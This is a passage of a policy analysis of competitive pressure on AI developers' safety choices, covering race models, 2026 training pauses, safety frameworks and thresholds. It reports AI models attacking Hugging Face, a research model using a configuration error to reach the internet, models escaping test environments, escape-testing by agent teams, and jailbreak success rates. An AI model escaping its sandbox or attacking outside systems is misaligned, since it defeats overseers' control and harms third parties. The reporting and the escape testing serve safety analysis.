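Developers may still doubt that a disaster would hurt them as much as it hurt the nuclear industry. If the government sees AI as vital to the economy and national security, it might help the companies recover instead of restricting them. That prospect would weaken the incentive that a shared reputation is supposed to provide. Trout notes that a harsh political backlash and a generous rescue are partly alternatives, so a developer that expects a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

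## The cost of safety measures in a race

Even a developer that fears a disaster has a commercial reason to keep a safety rule only if the rule's benefits to the company outweigh its drawbacks. The rule may spare the company the damage a disaster would do to it, but following the rule takes staff and computing power, and the company may lose some of its lead over rivals while it does the work.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $100 million and cuts by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and everybody else $200 billion. The measure is worth $200 million to the company, so it pays for itself. Now suppose it also delays a model by four weeks, and the company loses $500 million in sales to its rivals. The total cost of $600 million is three times what the company gains, although the world as a whole gains $2.2 billion. If every rival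 took the same four weeks, the company might lose only $50 million in sales, because customers would have no better model to switch to. At a total cost of $150 million, the measure would again be worth taking.

### Who benefits from a safety measure

Some of a developer's safety work pays for itself, and some mostly protects outsiders. The same is true of chemical companies, which gain more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, and guarding models against theft protects a developer's most valuable property. But if a developer holds back a model because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, the hospitals get most of the benefit and the developer loses the sales.

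Monitoring falls in between. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began checking much more of their activity for signs of break-ins or data theft. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The checks protect outsiders as well as OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI pays the full cost.

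Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can make some public-spirited measures profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

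This is Amodei's account of his own company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates overstate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in. A company also has more influence when it is ahead, so it has to keep racing to set the example. Amodei accepts that this speeds up the whole field.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game to show how competition can lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s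 and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains enough to close the gap between the worst possible team and the best. When μ is 10, abandoning precautions makes much less difference to who wins.

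Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

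se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams, n, and the enmity between them, e.

If every team instead knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it has to set its safety level, s, low enough that the runner-up won't take more risk to overtake it. If the capability gap between them is Δ, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ to win, and winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

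In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three versions, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
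| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams do not know their own or each other's capabilities. Knowing that it is behind, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to gamble on safety. The model does not cover what happens when teams can check one another's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

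Adding teams usually increases the danger. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks with safety.

The teams would all do better if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model to agreements that share the winner's gains, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams, full enmity and every team's capability known, each team's expected payoff is 1/30. If all five took full precautions, it would be 1/5, or six times as much.

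### The assumptions behind the danger

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out most of what could restrain a developer. In the model, the teams run a single race for one prize, and coming second earns nothing. Precautions never win customers or prevent costly mistakes. The teams cannot make binding agreements or punish one another later, and there is no government.

The model is too optimistic in one respect. In the model, a disaster wipes out everything the teams value, so they have a strong reason to avoid one. A real developer might survive a disaster that mainly hurt other people, and would have less reason to be careful.

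In newer models that relax some of these assumptions, caution can sustain itself if each company expects the other to be cautious. In one such model, from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round whether to advance safely by 1 step or unsafely by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The company in front wins a prize, but unsafe choices add to the risk that a company loses everything it has earned.

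*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates when caution is stable in a game like this, where two companies each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Both will be unsafe if a company that is always unsafe has less than about a 52% chance of losing everything, and both will be safe if that chance is above about 92%. In between, each company does best by copying the other, so they can settle into both being safe or both being unsafe. The exact thresholds depend on the size of the prize, but 52% is a very high chance of losing everything. In the experiment itself, falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option.

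*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or holding back can be a stable outcome. Greater danger, more patience and faster progress in safety research all favour holding back, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

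So developers that agree about the danger may still race if they don't trust each other to hold back.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough idea of how long a model stays in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks. A four-week delay for safety testing would therefore use up more than half of a typical model's time in the lead.

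The delay would not necessarily erase half of a company's advantage, because the company's own next model may be the one that takes the lead, and many customers choose a model for its price or because they already use it. The frequent changes in first place also suggest that companies have so far been able to survive losing it, which makes the real contest milder than the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

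But a developer that expects the race to end soon with one winner could still see a four-week delay as losing everything.

### Policies that make an exception for rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. METR's comparison of safety frameworks found that Anthropic had conditions for halting development, but the comparison dates from December 2025 and describes the older policy.

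There is a serious argument for such an exception, which RogerDearnaley illustrates with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the example, a careful developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, they all keep going.

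In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site that drew on TechCrunch. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

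The threat of lower safeguards in OpenAI's clause could deter rivals a little, as the prospect of retaliation does in a repeated game. But lowering safeguards is a poor punishment because most of the harm would fall on the public, and a reckless company might not care. The least careful developer could then set the standard for the rest.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite these exceptions, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed work on their most capable models in 2026. Most of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its general abilities.

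| Company | What it held back | How long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from September | Resumed on 1 October |
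| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period | Shelved on 28 September; OpenAI has since announced more powerful models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

OpenAI introduced its summer measures after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security required much engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted.

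OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found before resuming, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

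OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Eleven days is a little over a fifth of the median seven weeks at the top. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that pauses delay new models and so reduce income.

Some of that cost may have been recoverable, since a pause costs a company less if it can use the idle training chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

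OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. Its models had been escaping from their test environments, and another serious break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Few businesses would want to buy a model that ignores their limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These decisions show that a developer will accept some delay when its own model looks dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so purely to protect others.

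Anthropic's delay is a better test because no particular incident prompted it. The company's policy since February would have let it proceed without the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to protect its next model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

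But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei said this would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, although someone replied that an employee might well expose a fake pause.

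The delay may have gained the public little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, Anthropic has also given up much less than six weeks of its lead.

Lifland expects another of Anthropic's promises to have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures come from his group's forecasting model and are very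 uncertain, but they suggest that the stage at which a delay comes matters more than its length.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price change for a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have affected it. Still, it gives developers that fear the stock market's reaction to a short delay one reassuring example.

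### The case for slowing down together

Before Anthropic delayed its own model, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, that the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI was already moving in the same direction. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the company's view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

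Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are capable enough to study, so he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

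Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

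This is plausible for companies inside the agreement, since a delay they all share leaves their order unchanged. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes rivalry from two other sources of pressure to hurry: developers value earlier rewards more than later ones, and they ignore some of the harm that a disaster would do to others. Even a developer with no rivals would want its revenue soon, and might move faster than the public would like.

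The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic's example on evaluators, a measure that means giving up some privacy but need not delay a company's models.

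The response on speed was weaker. The White House Accord, signed 17 days later, set no limit on the rate of progress. When Amodei announced the six-week delay in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed common standards, so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they did not offer a matching delay.

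Companies cannot settle all of this among themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

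China also limits how long an American agreement could last. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. A slowdown of a year or two would usually be longer than that lead. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making American models harder to steal or copy. Lifland thinks that developers need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

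## Different beliefs about risk and different safety cultures

Companies have to agree roughly on how likely a disaster is without a costly rule, such as a shared delay, before they accept it. Suppose a disaster would cost a firm $100 billion and a safeguard costs $1 billion. A firm that thinks the safeguard would remove a 5% chance of disaster expects to save $5 billion, so it adopts the safeguard. A firm that puts the avoidable risk at 0.1% expects to save only $100 million, so it does not. Both firms are being rational, and the second is not free riding, because it would reject the safeguard even if every rival promised to adopt it.

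The firms can disagree about the size of the risk and still adopt the same safeguard. It is worth its cost at any avoidable risk above 1%, so firms that put that risk at 2% and 20% would both adopt it. If it cost only $50 million, the sceptical firm would adopt it too. Different beliefs therefore matter much more for long delays than for cheap measures such as sharing warnings.

Firms can also agree on a conditional rule. A developer that doubts its models will ever help anyone build a biological weapon loses little by promising stronger safeguards if a test shows they can. Capability thresholds work this way, although developers still have to agree on the test.

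There are no statistics on how often advanced AI causes disasters, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgment. Trout reviews research on how people and managers handle rare risks, and some of the patterns would lead developers to different estimates. People tend to either treat a very small probability as zero or give it far too much weight. Optimists may know the average risk but think their own is lower, so an optimistic developer could support a rule for its rivals but see little need to apply it to itself. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better.

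### How nuclear operators came to share a sense of duty

Rees attributes much of the nuclear industry's improvement after Three Mile Island to an "industrial morality", a shared idea of what a responsible operator owes other operators and the public. Gunningham and Rees argued in 1997 that economists had largely ignored this kind of influence because they study individuals more than groups.

A common background made the nuclear industry's safety culture easier to develop. Zack Pate, the INPO president who confronted Peach Bottom's owners, had commanded nuclear submarines and served as a special assistant to Admiral Hyman Rickover, according to the Naval Submarine League. Rickover built the US Navy's reactor programme and was famous for his strictness. Men like Pate came to the industry with an established idea of how to run a reactor.

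The utilities had also been through the same crisis. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) lists 97 cancelled plants, billions of dollars in lost capital and a severe loss of public trust among the industry's troubles. Ellis, a retired admiral who had led INPO, assumed in his talk's subtitle that other industries can't replicate the arrangement.

INPO did not have to persuade everyone. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason says he thinks it is hard to change adults' beliefs by direct persuasion and easier to change an organisation's practices and controls. People who have to work carefully may then come to believe in it. If he is right, AI developers could start with shared drills and training, and their beliefs might converge later.

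Written policies are not enough, however. The Deepwater Horizon Commission cites a British investigation of three incidents at BP. The investigation found that BP had set high expectations in its policies but had not consistently met them, partly because of its culture.

The utilities had motives besides duty. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the Commission as writing that they founded INPO because it was "in industry's self-interest". Insurance premiums and the threat of a shutdown also gave operators reason to take the new morality seriously, so we can't tell from the nuclear case how much a sense of duty would achieve without these incentives.

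### What the leaders of AI companies believe

The leaders of several American developers have warned of catastrophe for years. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Trout, Amodei that year put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a 20% chance of "annihilation" in a podcast interview in February 2025. Anyone who believes such estimates, and thinks that safeguards could remove even a tenth of the risk, should readily choose the $1 billion safeguard.

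Their statements in 2026 were more about speed. Altman said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed what it called broad agreement on the need for tools to slow development. Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea.

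Meta's position is less clear. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, but most of his letter was about the benefits of giving everybody a personal AI. A year later, Meta declined to tell Gold what it thought of pacing. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was much more direct, warning publicly of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

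In a rare public warning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, senior researcher Chen Deli told a conference in November 2025 that within 10 to 20 years AI could take over the remaining work that people do, and that technology companies would then need to act as society's defenders. His remarks are weak evidence of what DeepSeek's management believes, let alone what other Chinese developers believe.

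### What the safety frameworks leave out

Companies' safety frameworks show in more detail which dangers they plan for. The leading American developers all cover cyberattacks and at least chemical and biological weapons, but they differ in how they cover risks from models acting on their own. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta and xAI did not list automated AI research, and Meta also did not list loss of control or misalignment.

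Some smaller developers have a different idea of danger. The Canadian company Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. None of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese developer.

An omission does not prove that a company dismisses a danger. Meta employs a director of alignment and risk, and it has since signed the White House Accord, which requires controls on alignment.

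Even companies that list the same danger may measure it differently. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice making a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. On one reading, Meta could discount help that people can already get elsewhere. Its threshold would then become harder to cross as such help spread, while OpenAI's baseline would stay the same.

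The Frontier Model Forum could help its members settle such differences, but xAI and Chinese developers are not members. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, bringing the membership to six.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The best evidence that beliefs are converging is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of many AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

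The signatories were unusually senior. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Zhao (Meta) and Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment). Amodei was the only head of a leading developer among the first twenty names listed on the letter's website, although OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company.

Support was uneven. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the first day, gives these numbers:

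| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, though most of those employees don't build frontier models. The list of signatories is also not a survey of employees' views. Some employees won't have signed because they disagreed with the letter, and others because they feared their managers' reaction, although 267 people signed anonymously.

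The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down together. Laura Weidinger of Google began more cautiously, with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote about cyberattacks. The Decoder notes that the letter does not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree with one another.

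In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi considers this a strength because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or wanting to slow down now. The $50 million safeguard appeals to the sceptical firm for a similar reason. Developing tools to slow the whole industry is cheap, so someone who thinks the danger is small can still support it. Using them would be very expensive, and the letter doesn't show how many signatories would agree to that.

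It may still make later cooperation easier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no developer can realistically slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows the others see the problem, and knows that the others know this too. This could matter a great deal in a race where each company will be careful only if it expects its rivals to be.

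### Staff who change companies and incidents that change minds

People carry beliefs with them when they change jobs. Song signed the extinction statement in 2023 as a professor, and by 2026 she was helping to run AI research at Meta. Schulman worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines.

Employees who change companies over a disagreement can widen the differences in belief between developers. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and Anthropic has since attracted people who share their concerns. If the most worried employees keep moving to one developer, its rivals lose the people most likely to argue for caution.

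Incidents have mixed effects too. After the attack on Hugging Face, rival developers agreed to the Accord's clause on hacking. But The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* reports that the attack led prominent figures in the industry to defend open-weight models, while others opposed open release or asked governments to help slow development.

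### Open models and the convictions of founders

Disagreement over open release will probably persist even as the evidence improves, because it is partly about who should control AI. People who fear misuse will want developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, while people who fear a few companies holding too much power may see that ability as a threat.

Shortly before the pacing letter, many AI companies signed a letter supporting open models. The software developer Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Amodei said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, but he warned of cyber and biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

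Each side's belief also suits its business. Anthropic sells access to models on its own servers, so limits on copying the models protect its revenue. Developers of open models gain users by giving their models away, and Nvidia sells chips to both kinds of developer. People can hold these beliefs sincerely, but they find it easier to believe things that help their company. Trout adds that for many start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to survival than a rare disaster.

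Even leaders who agree that AI is very dangerous may not agree to hold back. Trout argues that the industry's leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. A leader who believes this and distrusts the other contenders has a reason to go faster. Amodei, for example, fears the dangers of AI but also fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than American companies do. Companies therefore need some agreement on whom to trust, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

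### How to tell sincere warnings from strategic ones

A developer may exaggerate the danger to make its product sound powerful or to encourage rules that burden its rivals. It may also play down the danger to avoid regulation and lawsuits. What its leaders say in public is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, unless they stand to lose something by saying it.

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere developer has a 90% chance of endorsing a popular letter and a strategic one has an 80% chance, an endorsement raises the outsider's confidence that the developer is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If a sincere developer has a 40% chance of delaying a profitable model and a strategic one has a 5% chance, a delay raises that confidence from 50% to 89%. If the developer doesn't delay, confidence falls only to 39%, because most sincere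 developers would also have released the model without delay. This may be why Trout can think that the leaders mean what they say and still conclude that their companies mostly put off dealing with catastrophic risks.

The best evidence of sincerity is a safety measure that a company takes at its own expense when its rivals do not and no law or recent accident compels it to. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this description fairly well. Its decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is evidence against sincerity, although a sincere company might also have concluded that pausing alone would do no good.

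A company also earns credibility by supporting rules that would hurt its own business most. It would prove little if Anthropic asked for limits on open models or Meta asked for limits on closed ones.

Warnings to investors are harder to interpret. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so it has a reason to be honest about catastrophic risks in its prospectus. But it also has a reason to list every conceivable danger, because a warning can protect it if shareholders later sue.

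Anthropic's dispute with the military was costly, but it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes about catastrophic accidents. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Employees of both companies objected, writing that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

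A company that sincerely wants to hear about dangers should also let its employees discuss them in public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a letter reported by The Hill that confidentiality agreements prevented this. They asked developers to stop forbidding criticism about risks. That change would do little harm to an honest company, but it would make it much harder for a dishonest one to tell the public one thing and its staff another.

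## The lack of agreed technical safety standards

Companies that agree about a danger still need a common way to tell when a model has become dangerous. Without one, each company can promise to stop when its models become dangerous and then decide for itself when that is.

A drink-driving limit has the four parts that a checkable rule needs. In England, the quantity is alcohol in the blood, the method is a breath or blood test, the limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, and the consequence of exceeding it is a driving ban. If the law only banned driving while "dangerously drunk", a driver and a police officer could sincerely disagree about whether the driver had broken it.

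Most AI safety frameworks define their capability thresholds in words rather than numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, are unusual in relying heavily on numerical test scores. Microsoft defends the use of words in its framework, arguing that the understanding of frontier risks is still developing and that companies need flexibility.

### Rules about procedures and rules about results

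A rule can require a company to follow a procedure, such as testing every model for cyberattack skills before release. It can instead require a result, such as that users can trick a released model into writing a working attack at most once in 1,000 attempts.

Rival companies agree more easily on procedures than on results, because each can keep its own methods and none expects to fail. To agree on results, they have to choose a test, and whichever company does badly on it will object. But because a company can prove it ran a test whatever the result, a procedural rule is also easier to satisfy on paper, as the chemical industry's code was.

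The main general standards for managing AI are procedural. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, draws on two of them: ISO 42001, an international standard for managing an organisation's use of AI, and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for identifying and handling risks. Neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model.

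Some procedural rules are still worth having because they are concrete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. An auditor could check this at any company without measuring the model's capabilities. OpenAI has continued the escape tests it ran during its September pause, which check the result as well as the procedure. Companies could probably agree on safeguards like these sooner than on a measure of danger.

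OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviews use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Another company could adopt the same stages with much weaker reviews, and its paperwork might look similar.

A good rule is not enough on its own. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well when any of four things was weak: the requirements, compliance checks, enforcement, or the organisation in charge.

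Mitch and colleagues also considered an industry-run scheme to certify AI developers' security. They expect it to set lenient rules to avoid deterring companies, although the industry's expertise could make those rules more practical. Under pure self-regulation, they expect standards to be uneven across the industry. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is close to the certification scheme, so its founders will also be tempted to set lenient rules.

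### How OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the line

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model in 2026 is a good test of how a threshold written in words works in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
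- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

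Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do serious damage, but it does not establish whether the model met OpenAI's definition. The published examples concern a few pieces of software, and the first condition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI did not say how many would be enough, or what result would have kept Astra below the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious view, but a less cautious company could have decided from the same results that Astra was not yet Critical, and claimed to be following the same rule.

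The decision also depended on the burden of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It did not conclude that the model was Critical until 1 September. A company that waited for positive proof would have treated Astra as below the threshold for those 25 days.

The framework also did not list the safeguards a Critical model needed. It required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified them, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

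One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch these, and it gave no pass mark for the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough. The company is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating such tricks, known as jailbreaks, and that system could eventually provide a pass mark.

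### Whether other companies would draw the line in the same place

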